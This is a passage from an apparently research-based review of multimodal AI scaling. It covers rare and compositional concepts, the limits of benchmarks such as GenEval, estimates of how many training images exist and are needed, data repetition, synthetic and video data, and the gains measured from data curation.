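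Part of the narrowing may come from the ceiling effect described above, because ImageNet scores have less room to rise. Rarity accounts for only some of the gap between the two tests, because telling a Cassin's finch from similar finches is also harder than telling a goldfish from a truck.

The team also used three image generators to make pictures of the 25 least frequent concepts and 25 of the most frequent, then checked whether the real photograph most similar to each picture showed the same concept. Scores for the rare concepts were lower by 13 points for Stable Diffusion XL, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. All three models date from before 2024, and the gaps alone don't show how well each model did on either group.

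### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

Rare concepts would matter less if a model could build them from common parts, as someone who has seen horses and stripes can picture a zebra from a description. Whether a model can do this also affects how much data it needs, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts. A vocabulary of 21,718 words contains about 236 million pairs, and no developer can collect many examples of each.

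Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested whether CLIP needs to have seen a combination of objects in training to match photographs and captions that contain it. They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept the examples whose objects all appear in the training data but never all together in one image-caption pair. CLIP then had to find the right photograph for each caption, or the right caption for each photograph, and succeeded if the answer was among its top ten.

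When CLIP searched for photographs, it did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. When it searched for captions, it did slightly worse. How often it succeeded depended on the frequency of the separate objects, combined as a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_n)^(1/n)

If one object has 1 million examples and the other has 100, f_avg is the square root of the product of the two counts, or 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten has the same effect on f_avg, but it takes 900 more examples of the rare object or 9 million more of the common one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore advise balancing objects in the data. On this account, the amount of data needed grows with the number of concepts, not the number of pairs.

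Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, reached a gloomier conclusion. They measured how unusual a pairing is by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI = ln(p(A and B) / (p(A)·p(B)))

Here p is the share of captions that contain a word or a pair of words. If A and B each appear in 1% of captions, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is 2.3. If they appear together in 0.001%, the PMI is −2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies corrects for pairs that are rare only because their words are rare.

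They then used an image generator, Flux.1-dev, to draw 200,000 scenes that each combine an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether CLIP could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. CLIP is thus worse at recognising a familiar object, such as a broom, when it stands next to something unexpected.

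Among four CLIP models trained on the same data, the gap was 14.8 points for the smallest and 13.4 for the largest, so a larger model hardly helped. In "Let It Wag!", by contrast, a larger model closed a third of the gap on rare objects.

Qu and Xie got a similar result with real photographs by pasting a small picture of another object into them. An unlikely addition lowered the score by up to 10 points. Further training on pasted pictures cut this loss to 1 point but made almost no difference on the generated scenes, so the model had learned to handle pasted objects but not unusual combinations in general. The effect also carries over to LLaVA, an assistant that uses CLIP to process images. LLaVA answered fewer questions correctly when the question and answer combined concepts in unusual ways, and it tended to answer "yes" when the concepts often go together, whatever the picture showed.

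The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues count a caption with five nouns as new if the five never appear together in the training data, even when the model has seen every pair among them many times. Their pictures contain so many background objects that 89% to 98% of the photographs in the caption search qualified as new combinations. Finding the right answer among the top ten is also easier than choosing one class out of a thousand, and a model can do it by checking for each object separately. CLIP can therefore handle new combinations, but it makes more mistakes the stranger they are. A loss of 14 points is a real weakness, but it is far from the total failure one would expect if every pair needed its own examples.

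Neither study covers how well models match properties and positions to objects, such as which of two objects is red or which is on the left. *Long Story Short* (2025) finds that CLIP-type models that are better at matching long captions also tend to do better on tests of this ability, across architectures and training methods. It is harder to say whether training on long captions causes the improvement, because SigLIP, one of the strongest models, had no special training on them.

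Image generators fail in a related way. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a request for a dolphin with thorns. The model can draw dolphins and thorns separately, but nearly all the dolphins in its training data are smooth. As it removes the noise, the picture drifts towards an ordinary dolphin and the thorns disappear. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of a cheerleading toad and also attributes the failure to such things being very rare in the training data.

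Several remedies leave the trained model unchanged. One, R2F, has a language model write a more ordinary prompt related to the rare one, such as "horned animal" for "horned raccoon", and uses it to guide the removal of noise. According to *ADAPT* (2026), this improves rare combinations, but the results vary because R2F's language model, GPT-4o, words its answers differently each time. *ADAPT* replaces those answers with a score computed from the generator's own attention. Extra guidance could not help if the network lacked the ability, so at least some failures on combinations of known parts come from how the model is sampled, and more training data is only one way to fix them.

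### What current tests can still detect

Image generators have improved so quickly on tests of composition that scores on the best-known test, GenEval, are close to the maximum in some categories. The table uses GenEval scores from *Nucleus-Image* (2026) to compare that report's mixture-of-experts image generator with Qwen-Image, a generator with 20 billion parameters. A score of 1 means every picture passed.

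| GenEval category | Qwen-Image | Nucleus-Image |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Colours matched to objects | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Drawing one named object is solved on this test, and drawing two is nearly solved. Position scores have changed the most. FLUX.1 Dev, which generated Qu and Xie's scenes, scores 0.22 on position, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scores 0.34. The models differ in data, design and later training as well as size, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain from 0.22 to 0.85 came from scale.

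Some of the gain on such tests may come from outside the image model. *Lens* (2026) describes a text-to-image system in which a language model rewrites each GenEval prompt before the image is drawn. The language model also receives the test's metadata, which lists the objects, counts, colours and positions that the scoring software will check. Its instructions are to follow the metadata wherever it differs from the prompt, and to phrase the new prompt so that GenEval can easily verify the picture. This is a sensible way to find out what the image model can draw when the request is perfectly clear. But the resulting score isn't comparable with one from the original prompts, and a higher score could reflect better rewriting with no change in the image model. Reasoning before drawing may well help ordinary users too, although their requests don't come with this metadata.

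The scoring software also has problems. For *SANEval*, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,250 prompts with pictures from six leading generators and compared several automatic scorers on the part that all of them could handle. GenEval's verdicts had almost no correlation (−0.030) with the judgements they are meant to match. The researchers' new scorer reached 0.222, which is better but still weak.

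That finding weakens the evidence from Bu and colleagues, who used GenEval as one of their three picture scores. When all the pictures come from strong generators, most differences are subtle and a crude scorer will miss them. But it can still distinguish a model with 1.5 billion parameters from one with 8 billion if the smaller one often leaves out an object.

Test designers have responded with harder tests. *FiRe* (2026), which adds a reasoning step to image generation, also evaluates on GenEval++, partly because scores on it are slower to reach the top. GenEval++ prompts combine several colours, counts, sizes and positions. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) tests 25 models that read images, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 1,038 crowded pictures. Each picture has a checked reference description, averaging 770 words, and its own list of details to verify.

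A model that scores well on GenEval can look weaker on a harder test. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) tests 23 image generators on ten kinds of spatial task and scores each image by whether questions about it have the right answers. Qwen-Image, which scores 0.87 on GenEval, gets 60.6% on this test. It reaches about 80% on the tasks that involve interaction between objects, but only 28.6% and 30.8% on two of the three that require spatial reasoning. Newer generators may already do better, since Qwen-Image dates from 2025. Still, its results show that an overall average can hide large weaknesses, and that average can keep rising for a long time through gains on tasks the model already does fairly well.

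## Whether the supply of images and captions runs short

Scaling works only while developers can find more training data. The Abra results can be used to estimate how many images a larger generator needs, and published datasets and estimates for the whole web show how many exist.

### How many images a larger generator needs

Chickering and colleagues put the best split at about 200 image tokens per parameter, so D = 200N. With the usual cost of 6ND, training compute is then

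C = 6 × N × 200N = 1,200N²

and a budget of C FLOPs suits a model with √(C/1,200) parameters. Dividing its 200N tokens by 1,024 gives the number of 512×512 images.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Image tokens | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.9 billion | 0.6 trillion | 0.56 billion |
| 10²³ | 9.1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 billion |
| 10²⁴ | 29 billion | 5.8 trillion | 5.6 billion |
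| 10²⁵ | 91 billion | 18 trillion | 18 billion |

Only the first row is close to what the Abra team measured. The rows for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOPs extrapolate to 100 and 1,000 times the compute of the largest run. The last column counts training examples, so an image that the model trains on twice counts twice.

The number of images needed grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute needs about 3.2 times the images. The square root also limits the effect of errors in the rule. Given the evaluation noise in the Abra study, the optimum could be anywhere from 180 to 270 tokens per parameter, but this range changes the figure for 10²⁴ FLOPs only from 5.3 to 6.6 billion images. Resolution has a larger effect. The same compute needs about 20 billion images at 256×256 pixels and 2.8 billion at 768×768, using the optimum measured at each size. Training the Abra models took somewhat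 more compute than 6ND, so a given amount of compute would process slightly fewer images than the table lists.

### How many images exist

Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their builders extract the address of each picture and its alt-text, a short description that web authors attach to it. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion such pairs, and Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, count 2.3 billion with English captions. The builders of DataComp published CommonPool, a pool of 12.8 billion pairs, and selected the 1.4 billion pairs of DataComp-1B from it. MONET, an open collection from Jasper Research, has 103.8 million images that passed much stricter filters.

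According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, companies have private datasets of 100 billion image-caption pairs or more. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the broadest estimate, of around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet.

Solving the formula above for C gives C = 0.03D². The table lists the largest compute-optimal run that each stock could supply by this formula if the model trained on every image once, at 1,024 tokens per image.

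| Stock | Images | Largest run (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| MONET | 104 million | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 6 × 10²² |
| LAION-5B, English captions | 2.3 billion | 2 × 10²³ |
| LAION-5B, all | 5.85 billion | 10²⁴ |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Large private datasets | 100 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate for the internet | 10 trillion | 3 × 10³⁰ |

Adding up the sizes of the open collections overstates the supply of images and captions, because the collections come from the same archive and overlap heavily. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) left DataComp-1B out of its sources for this reason.

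The last row is also the least certain. Epoch AI derived the number of images from an estimate that people take about 1 trillion photographs a year, so it includes photographs that stay on people's phones. The video figure has a better basis, an estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos averaging about 10 minutes.

Epoch AI also converted its images into tokens at 22 per image, about what a very efficient encoder might need to describe an image to a language model. On that basis, all the world's images come to 220 trillion tokens, roughly as much as the usable public text. At the Abra models' 1,024 tokens per image, the same images would come to 10,000 trillion. Forecasts that count visual data in tokens can therefore differ about 50-fold even when they are based on the same number of images.

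### How many a developer can use

Open datasets usually consist of links and captions, and each user has to download the pictures. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, found that 98.3 million of 128 million links in a CommonPool sample still worked. DataComp's builders had downloaded the images when they assembled the pool in 2023, so about 23% had become unreachable within roughly two years. Video links fail more often. Hochlehnert and colleagues tried 130 million and could download about 60%. A working link can also lead to a different picture, since the owner of the address can replace the file.

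Many of the remaining images come from sites that forbid scraping (automated bulk downloading). Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 hosts that supply the most English-language samples. These hosts supply about 45% of all the English samples, and about 60% of their samples came from sites that forbid scraping, so such sites supply at least a quarter of the English total. Lee and colleagues also found watermarks on 106 of 955 randomly chosen images, which gives an estimate of 9% to 13% for the whole pool.

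Site owners can also post a robots.txt file, which names crawlers and lists the pages they should avoid. Of the addresses that Lee and colleagues checked on the 50 hosts, 84% returned such a file, though a file can give every crawler full access. In Germany, these instructions are legally enforceable, with exceptions for scientific research. The terms evidently did not keep the images out of CommonPool, so they reduce the supply mainly for developers who choose to follow them or fear a lawsuit.

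Quality filters remove far more image-caption pairs than dead links or restrictive terms do. Aubin and colleagues started MONET with 2.9 billion pairs, nearly all from LAION-5B's English part and COYO, another Common Crawl collection. They dropped images that were smaller than 512×512 pixels or scored below 5 on an automatic measure of visual appeal. About 91 million images from the two collections, or 3%, passed both tests. Later steps to remove unsafe pictures, duplicates, stock photographs and watermarks eliminated comparatively few.

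If private datasets lost images at the same rate, 100 billion pairs would become about 3 billion, enough for one pass at 3 × 10²³ FLOPs instead of 3 × 10²⁶. But much of this shortage is a choice, because developers can accept plainer or smaller pictures, as DataComp's builders did when they kept 11% of their pool.

Captions are no longer scarce in the same way, because vision-language models can write them, but this takes compute. Captioning took about 79% of the 175,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) that Aubin and colleagues used for MONET, or nearly 5 seconds of chip time per image. At that rate, captioning 5.6 billion images would take 7.5 million GPU-hours. By comparison, training a model with 10²⁴ FLOPs would take about 350,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, using Epoch AI's assumptions about their speed. Aubin and colleagues used several captioning models for each image,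 and a single lightweight one would take much less compute.

### Growing the model without new data

A developer who runs out of images can still enlarge the model, but the gain is limited under the formula from the first section. If α = β = 1/3, the two parts of the reducible loss are equal at the best split, so even an infinitely large model would remove only one of them and halve the reducible loss. Scaling the model and data together achieves the same reduction with 64 times the compute. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit for text, where growing a model on a fixed dataset can be worth up to about a 100-fold increase in compute before progress levels off.

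Using a larger model to make up for limited data probably helps less for images. With exponents of 1/2, close to the values that Khandelwal and colleagues fitted for images, even an infinitely large model could at most halve the reducible loss, which takes only 16 times the compute when data is not limited. The Abra models also had a much higher loss when they trained on too little data for their size. Developers therefore try to extend the supply of data by repeating it, generating more or using video.

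### Repeating the same images

Khandelwal and colleagues measured repetition by training models on 5 billion distinct image tokens up to five times, with enough text to bring every run to 100 billion tokens. Five passes, or 25 billion image tokens, did no better than 15 billion fresh ones, and often did worse. They fitted the value of r passes, measured in passes over fresh data, as

φ(r) = 1 + R·(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R))

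The constant R is the most that repetition can ever add. It came out at 1.00 for images.

| Pass | Value of this pass | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 63% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.86 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.95 |
| 5 | 3% | 1.98 |

The total benefit of training repeatedly on the same data never exceeds that of two passes' worth of fresh data. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that more than two passes are rarely worth the compute, though the cut-off depends on what else a developer could train on. In their worked example, a model with 15 trillion text tokens and 1 trillion image tokens available does best when it trains on only 9.7 trillion of the text tokens and repeats the images 2.6 times.

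Text can be repeated more often, at least when training dense models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, fixed the total number of training tokens and reduced the number of distinct ones, so that models trained on the same text 2, 4, 8 or more times. Dense models with 80 million parameters got only slightly worse with up to 8 passes. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters got noticeably worse from 4 passes and fell behind the dense models at 32.

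The damage depended on total parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. Repetition hurt a dense model with 200 million parameters more than a mixture of experts with 158 million and less than one with 244 million, although both mixtures used only 80 million per token. Jha and colleagues also found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts settles early in training. Each expert then trains on nearly the same small set of tokens in every pass, which makes them easier to memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, let the mixtures beat dense models even beyond 64 passes, but no remedy fully matched fresh data.

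Khandelwal and colleagues cite this study and acknowledge that repeated images may have had low value partly because they used a mixture of experts. Their largest model also had 8.3 billion parameters for 5 billion distinct image tokens, or less than one token per parameter, while the largest Abra model had about 50 tokens per parameter.

Another reason diffusion models may cope better with repeated images is that the random noise and its proportion are new each time they train on an image. This changes the prediction task, whereas a next-token predictor has the same sequence to predict in every pass. The largest Abra model made 7.7 passes over its images, half of them after it had reached the optimum. According to Khandelwal's formula, that second half would have been worth only 0.06 of a fresh pass, so the model should have almost stopped improving. The Abra fits show no obvious sign of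 this, and leaving that model out moves the estimated optimum only from 199 to 195 tokens per parameter. This evidence is indirect, because no run compared repeated images with fresh ones. A low loss also doesn't rule out memorisation, and Aubin and colleagues removed near-duplicates from MONET partly because diffusion models can memorise images that recur often in training.

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs would use 5.6 billion examples, which DataComp-1B could supply in four passes. If four passes do no harm, this open dataset is already large enough, leaving aside dead links. If Khandelwal's formula applies, the four passes are equivalent to only 2.7 billion fresh examples, and the part of the loss due to limited data would be about 45% higher than with 5.6 billion fresh ones.

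Repetition also affects how strict a filter should be. Jha and colleagues compared raw web text with a filtered version that keeps 2.4% of it. One pass over the raw text gave a better model than 32 passes over the filtered text. They expect a looser filter with fewer repeats to beat both. MONET's first filters were about as strict, so a developer who wanted as many training examples as the raw web pairs provide would face a similar choice between using the raw pairs and repeating the filtered ones. No one has yet run that comparison for an image generator.

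### Synthetic images

A developer can also train on images from an existing generator. The main risk is model collapse, in which small errors build up as each model learns from the output of the one before.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose the data are numbers with variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread), and each "model" is just the average and variance of n numbers drawn from the previous model. The sample's variance around its own average is, on average, smaller than that of its source by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After k generations, the expected variance is

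σ²·(1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, only 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations, and unusual values are much rarer. But if a quarter of every sample comes from the original data, the expected variance settles at about 98% of σ².

Aubin and colleagues tested one generation of this process by training six diffusion models on different mixtures of ImageNet photographs and images from FLUX.2-klein-4B, an existing generator. They measured diversity by how much ten images made from the same prompt differed.

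| Synthetic share | FID (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 8.3 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 7.2 | 0.59 |
| 100% | 15.0 | 0.47 |

Synthetic images did no clear harm when they made up as much as 75% of the training images, and they made the generated pictures match their prompts better. Without any real images, FID nearly doubled and diversity fell by a fifth. Part of the rise in FID may come from the test, which compares the generated pictures with ImageNet photographs, but the loss of diversity doesn't depend on that comparison.

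This result is more encouraging for developers who want to supplement real images than for those who have run out of them. The small models could learn from FLUX.2-klein-4B because it was already trained and can depict far more than ImageNet contains. A company building the best generator in the world has no stronger one to learn from. The experiment also covered only one generation of training on synthetic images, whereas collapse is a risk over many. About 13% of MONET is synthetic, and Aubin and colleagues did not test how such images affect large-scale training. They label every synthetic image so that users can remove it, which is harder to do with generated images picked up by a web crawl.

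Generating synthetic images also takes compute. Training uses 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, 2 of them for the forward pass. A generator that runs 50 steps with two predictions per step, as guidance requires, uses 50 × 2 × 2 = 200. Making an image therefore takes about 33 times as much compute as training on it once with a model of the same size. A generator that needs only four steps and no guidance takes about 1.3 times as much.

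Epoch AI argues that synthetic data works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with code that has to pass a test. A developer could generate many pictures and keep only the good ones, but automatic scorers agree only weakly with the judgements they are meant to match, as the SANEval results showed. Errors the scorer misses would pass into the next model's training data.

### Video as a new stock

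Hochlehnert and colleagues built LAION-BVD, the largest open video dataset, by collecting 1.3 billion video links and downloading 80 million videos totaling 13.5 million hours. That is about 49 billion seconds, or 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for all video on the internet. (On its project page, LAION (2026) still cites an earlier title that gives 10 million hours.)

The number of images LAION-BVD is equivalent to depends on how much its frames differ. Epoch AI counts one second of video as one image, which would make LAION-BVD about half as large as the private collections of 100 billion pairs. But the frames of a single shot often show nearly the same thing. Hochlehnert and colleagues cut a sample of the videos at scene changes, which gave clips averaging 11 seconds, and estimate that the full collection would yield 1.8 billion clips. At one image per clip, the dataset would be only slightly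 larger than DataComp-1B. The true value is probably between these two figures, since something new can appear during a shot.

Video also adds different kinds of pictures. Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted 300 million frames, captioned them with a model and found that they differ visibly from typical web images. CLIP models trained on these frames did well at matching pictures with captions. The team did not train an image generator, so it is still unclear how much such frames would improve one. Tong and colleagues found that uncaptioned video does little harm to a model's text ability, but it can't replace captioned images.

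Access is the larger obstacle. Downloading the videos took 2,000 virtual servers and a network of residential internet connections, because video platforms can restrict bulk downloads. LAION released the dataset for research only, so companies can't use it in commercial products. The companies that run the large video platforms don't face these obstacles with their own videos.

### Whether data or compute runs out first

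Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, while total installed AI compute has grown about 2.3 times a year. A newer Epoch AI estimate, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5 times a year. Because the need for images grows with the square root of compute, it would rise about 2 to 2.2 times a year at the growth rate of training compute, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times at the growth rates of installed compute and new chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the supply of photographs grows only about 10% a year, with about 1 trillion added to a stock of 10 trillion.

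Data would therefore run short eventually if nothing else changed, but how soon depends on the starting compute. From a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs, compute would have to grow 315-fold before a single pass used up 100 billion private pairs. That would take about four years if compute grew 4 to 5 times a year, or six to seven years if it grew 2.3 to 2.5 times a year.

Academic groups and small companies run out of compute before they run out of data. One pass through DataComp-1B could provide enough data for a training run of 6 × 10²² FLOPs, six times the largest Abra budget. Much smaller datasets can also produce good models. Aubin and colleagues trained a 4.1-billion-parameter generator on MONET alone, and it scored 0.74 on GenEval, compared with 0.66 for FLUX.1 Dev, which has 12 billion parameters.

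A large company building a dedicated image generator could reach the limits of its data much sooner, because it already owns far more compute than such models have used. In 2024, the largest amount of compute used by any vision-only model in Epoch AI's database was 4 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a hundredth of the compute used for leading language models. Training an image generator with a hundred times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, would take about 36 billion images. Private collections are reported to be at least that large, but they would fall short if strict filters left only 3% of their images, or about 3 billion. Four passes over those 3 billion would support about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, assuming the repetition did no harm.

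A single model for text and images needs fewer images than a dedicated image generator trained with the same compute. Suppose it trains on 20 tokens per parameter and 30% of the tokens come from images, within the range of 10% to 40% that Epoch AI reports for multimodal models. A run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would then need about 5 billion images, a tenth of what the dedicated generator would need. At 10²⁹ FLOPs, the level Epoch AI expects for the largest models by 2030, it would need about 170 billion images and 400 trillion text tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only about 300 trillion usable text tokens exist, so text would probably run short at least as soon as images. If the share of images has to grow with model size, as Tong and colleagues forecast, images would become the tighter limit.

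Examples of rare subjects run short at any compute budget. A concept found once in 10 million image-caption pairs would have about 560 examples in a training run of 10²⁴ FLOPs, and only about 1,800 in a run with ten times the compute.

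## What data curation changes

The supply estimates above treat all image-caption pairs as equally useful. Data curation can help a model learn more from each pair, and so more from a limited supply. It is harder to establish whether curation also makes the loss fall faster as the dataset grows.

### Fixing the model and varying the data

Researchers used to judge datasets by the models trained on them, which also differed in architecture and compute. In 2023, DataComp removed those differences by fixing the model, the training compute and the tests. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) reuses these rules to test how well AI agents curate data.

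In DataComp, entrants filter a pool of image-text pairs and train a version of CLIP on what they keep. The four pools range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. The model trains on as many samples as the pool contains, so an entrant who keeps a tenth of the pool trains on each pair ten times.

Gadre and colleagues found that training on a small, strictly filtered set could work better than training on a larger one from the same pool. The table gives the ImageNet accuracies that Nezhurina and colleagues list for three CLIP models with the same image-encoder design.

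| Training data | Samples seen in training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private 400 million pairs | 12.8 billion | 75.5% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 75.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 12.8 billion | 79.2% |

The DataComp model beat the LAION model by 4 points with little more than a third of the training. The LAION model had trained on each pair about 17 times, so repetition may explain part of the gap.

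Dead links also shrink the pools. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) reports downloading only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million pairs in the smallest pool. Teams that download a pool in different years therefore train on different data, and a fair comparison requires retraining the older baselines on the pairs that are still available.

### Removing duplicates and mismatched pairs

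A curation pipeline usually begins by removing duplicates, because the same product photo can appear on thousands of web pages. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, developers use an image encoder to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then look for pictures with nearly the same numbers. Removing duplicates leaves more compute for new examples, but if the similarity threshold is too loose, the pipeline can treat photos of two similar finch species as duplicates and discard images a model needs to tell the species apart.

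The next step is filtering. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 report on a DataComp entry, describes a pipeline that first drops pairs whose image or text is obviously poor on its own. It then checks whether the two match, and tightens the criteria from stage to stage. The match is usually measured by the CLIP score:

score = (u·v) / (|u|·|v|)

Here u is the list of numbers that CLIP computes for the image, and v is the list for the caption. The score is near 1 if u and v point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated. LAION kept pairs that scored above 0.28, about 10% of the pairs in the crawl.

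The CLIP score also favours pictures that contain their own caption as printed text, such as posters. A model learns little about objects from these pictures. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes T-MARS, which masks any text in the picture, recomputes the score and drops the lower-scoring half of the pairs.

A harder problem to fix is that the filter can only recognise what CLIP has learned. If CLIP's training data contained few wormsnakes, a correctly labelled photograph of one may get a low score, and the filter then removes an example that the next model needs. Filtering with CLIP can also reduce the range of cultures represented in a dataset.

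Some teams train a separate network to filter the data. The best known, DFN, keeps 15% of the DataComp pool, according to *HQ-CLIP* (Wei and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers try to limit how much variety filtering removes. In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, the best mixtures favour image-text pairs that are likely to match but keep the selection diverse.

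### Rewriting captions

Developers can keep a poorly captioned picture by having a vision-language model write a new caption. The new caption usually describes more of the picture than the alt-text did, but it can lose information found only on the web page. A captioning model that doesn't recognise a wormsnake will write "a small brown snake" where the page gave the right name. Rewriting every caption could therefore make rare concepts rarer in the training text. This is one reason to keep some original captions, as Chickering and colleagues did for the Abra models.

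To measure another drawback, Tong and colleagues trained models on three sources of captions: web captions from the MetaCLIP collection, synthetic captions for MetaCLIP pictures, and captions from the stock-photo agency Shutterstock. They also measured how far the wording of each source was from ordinary web text, on a scale where 0 means that the representations of the two texts point in the same direction.

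| Caption source | Distance from web text | Ability it helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Web captions | 0.196 | Predicting text |
| Stock-photo captions | 0.215 | Generating pictures |
| Rewritten captions | 0.286 | Answering questions about pictures |

Text prediction worsened more with the two sources least like web text, especially on a second text collection that differed from the training data. Three sources are too few to show that dissimilarity to web text caused the larger decline, but the explanation is plausible because a model trained on many tokens of long picture descriptions gets less practice at predicting other kinds of writing.

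No single source was best at everything, so the models learned to write captions from the web pairs and to generate images from the stock photos. This combination kept most of the strengths of both. Stock photos also look better than typical web images, so their advantage in generation may come as much from the quality of the images as from the captions.

### Rebalancing concepts and choosing the mixture

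Filtering determines whether a model trains on an example, and rebalancing determines how often. In *Concept Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language Image Pretraining*, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) label the concepts in each image-text pair and then choose the make-up of each training batch. A developer can set the distribution of concepts to suit a particular use and change it later without rebuilding the dataset.

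Rebalancing can only repeat the examples of a rare concept that the dataset already has. For instance, showing a model 560 examples ten times each gives 5,600 views, but by Khandelwal and colleagues' estimate of the value of repetition, these are equivalent to at most about 1,100 fresh examples. In the earlier illustration, going from 560 to 1,100 examples adds about 3 points of accuracy.

Developers also have to decide how to divide the training budget among whole datasets, such as captions, documents, charts and plain text. Even five datasets in steps of 10% allow 1,001 mixtures, too many to test at full scale. *DecoupleMix* (2026) surveys methods that work around this. One is to train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts the result from the proportions, and use it to choose a mixture that nobody has trained. But the best mixture for a small model may not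 suit a large one, which would be the case if, as Tong and colleagues forecast, the need for images outgrows the need for text.

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of data mixtures for vision-language models. It applied DataComp's method to 160 datasets of captioned images, documents with pictures, plain text and instruction data (questions or requests paired with answers), with 6 trillion tokens in total. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens.

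Farina and colleagues found that mixing data mattered more than filtering it. Mixtures with a large share of instruction data outperformed mixtures dominated by captions, by a margin that grew with scale. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture scored 63.6% on 33 benchmarks, 5.4 points more than with *FineVision*, a leading open training set for such models.

This result seems to contradict the original DataComp, where filtering produced the large gains. It also differs from *DataComp-LM* (2024), the version for text, which found that filtering with a trained model was a key step. The starting data probably explains the difference. Those two benchmarks begin with raw web data, most of which is poor, while Farina and colleagues began with datasets that other teams had already built and often cleaned, so a further filter had less to remove.

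Instruction data also resemble the tests, since most vision-language benchmarks consist of questions about pictures. A mixture with many questions and answers may teach a model the benchmark format as well as improve its understanding. The best mixture for an image generator, which doesn't answer questions, could be quite different.

### What a full pipeline gained

DatologyAI tested most of these steps together, along with synthetic examples. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, the company started from about 10 million examples in the open MAmmoTH-VL collection and trained the same models for 25 billion tokens with and without curation. The table shows average scores for the 2-billion-parameter model.

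| Benchmarks | Uncurated data | Curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 that shaped the curation | 55.1 | 70.5 | 15.4 |
| 7 of those 11, without tests of locating objects | 68.8 | 73.6 | 4.8 |
| 9 that played no part in the curation | 52.2 | 59.4 | 7.2 |

Four of the 11 benchmarks test whether the model can locate an object in a picture. Their scores rose by an average of 34 points, which accounts for about 80% of the 15.4-point overall gain. The model trained on curated data did learn the skill. It marked the right region more often under every standard of precision, and the improvement was clearest under the strictest, where success rose from 15% to 70%. But the model trained on uncurated data had learned the skill poorly and unreliably. Under a looser standard, it averaged 41%, with a standard deviation of 14 points between training runs that differed only in their random starting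 values.

The 7.2-point gain on the other nine benchmarks is the better estimate of the general effect of curation. It is larger than the 4.8-point gain on the seven benchmarks that influenced the curation but don't involve locating objects, so the improvement does not come only from preparing for the tests. Results improved on all nine, including one that requires comparing several pictures, although the training data contained only single images.

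Curation also made the models' responses shorter, which reduced the compute per response by 24% to 45%, depending on model size. On 67 questions that required recognising something specific, such as a brand or a bird species, the curated model did better on 44 and worse on none. AI agents proposed these questions and DatologyAI's staff checked the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the benchmarks.

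The headline comparisons with other companies' models need more caution. DatologyAI reports that its 2-billion-parameter model beats InternVL3.5-2B by 9.9 points with about 17 times less training compute, and comes within 1.8 points of Qwen3-VL-2B with about 87 times less. The other models also went through training stages that DatologyAI's model skipped, which counts in DatologyAI's favour.

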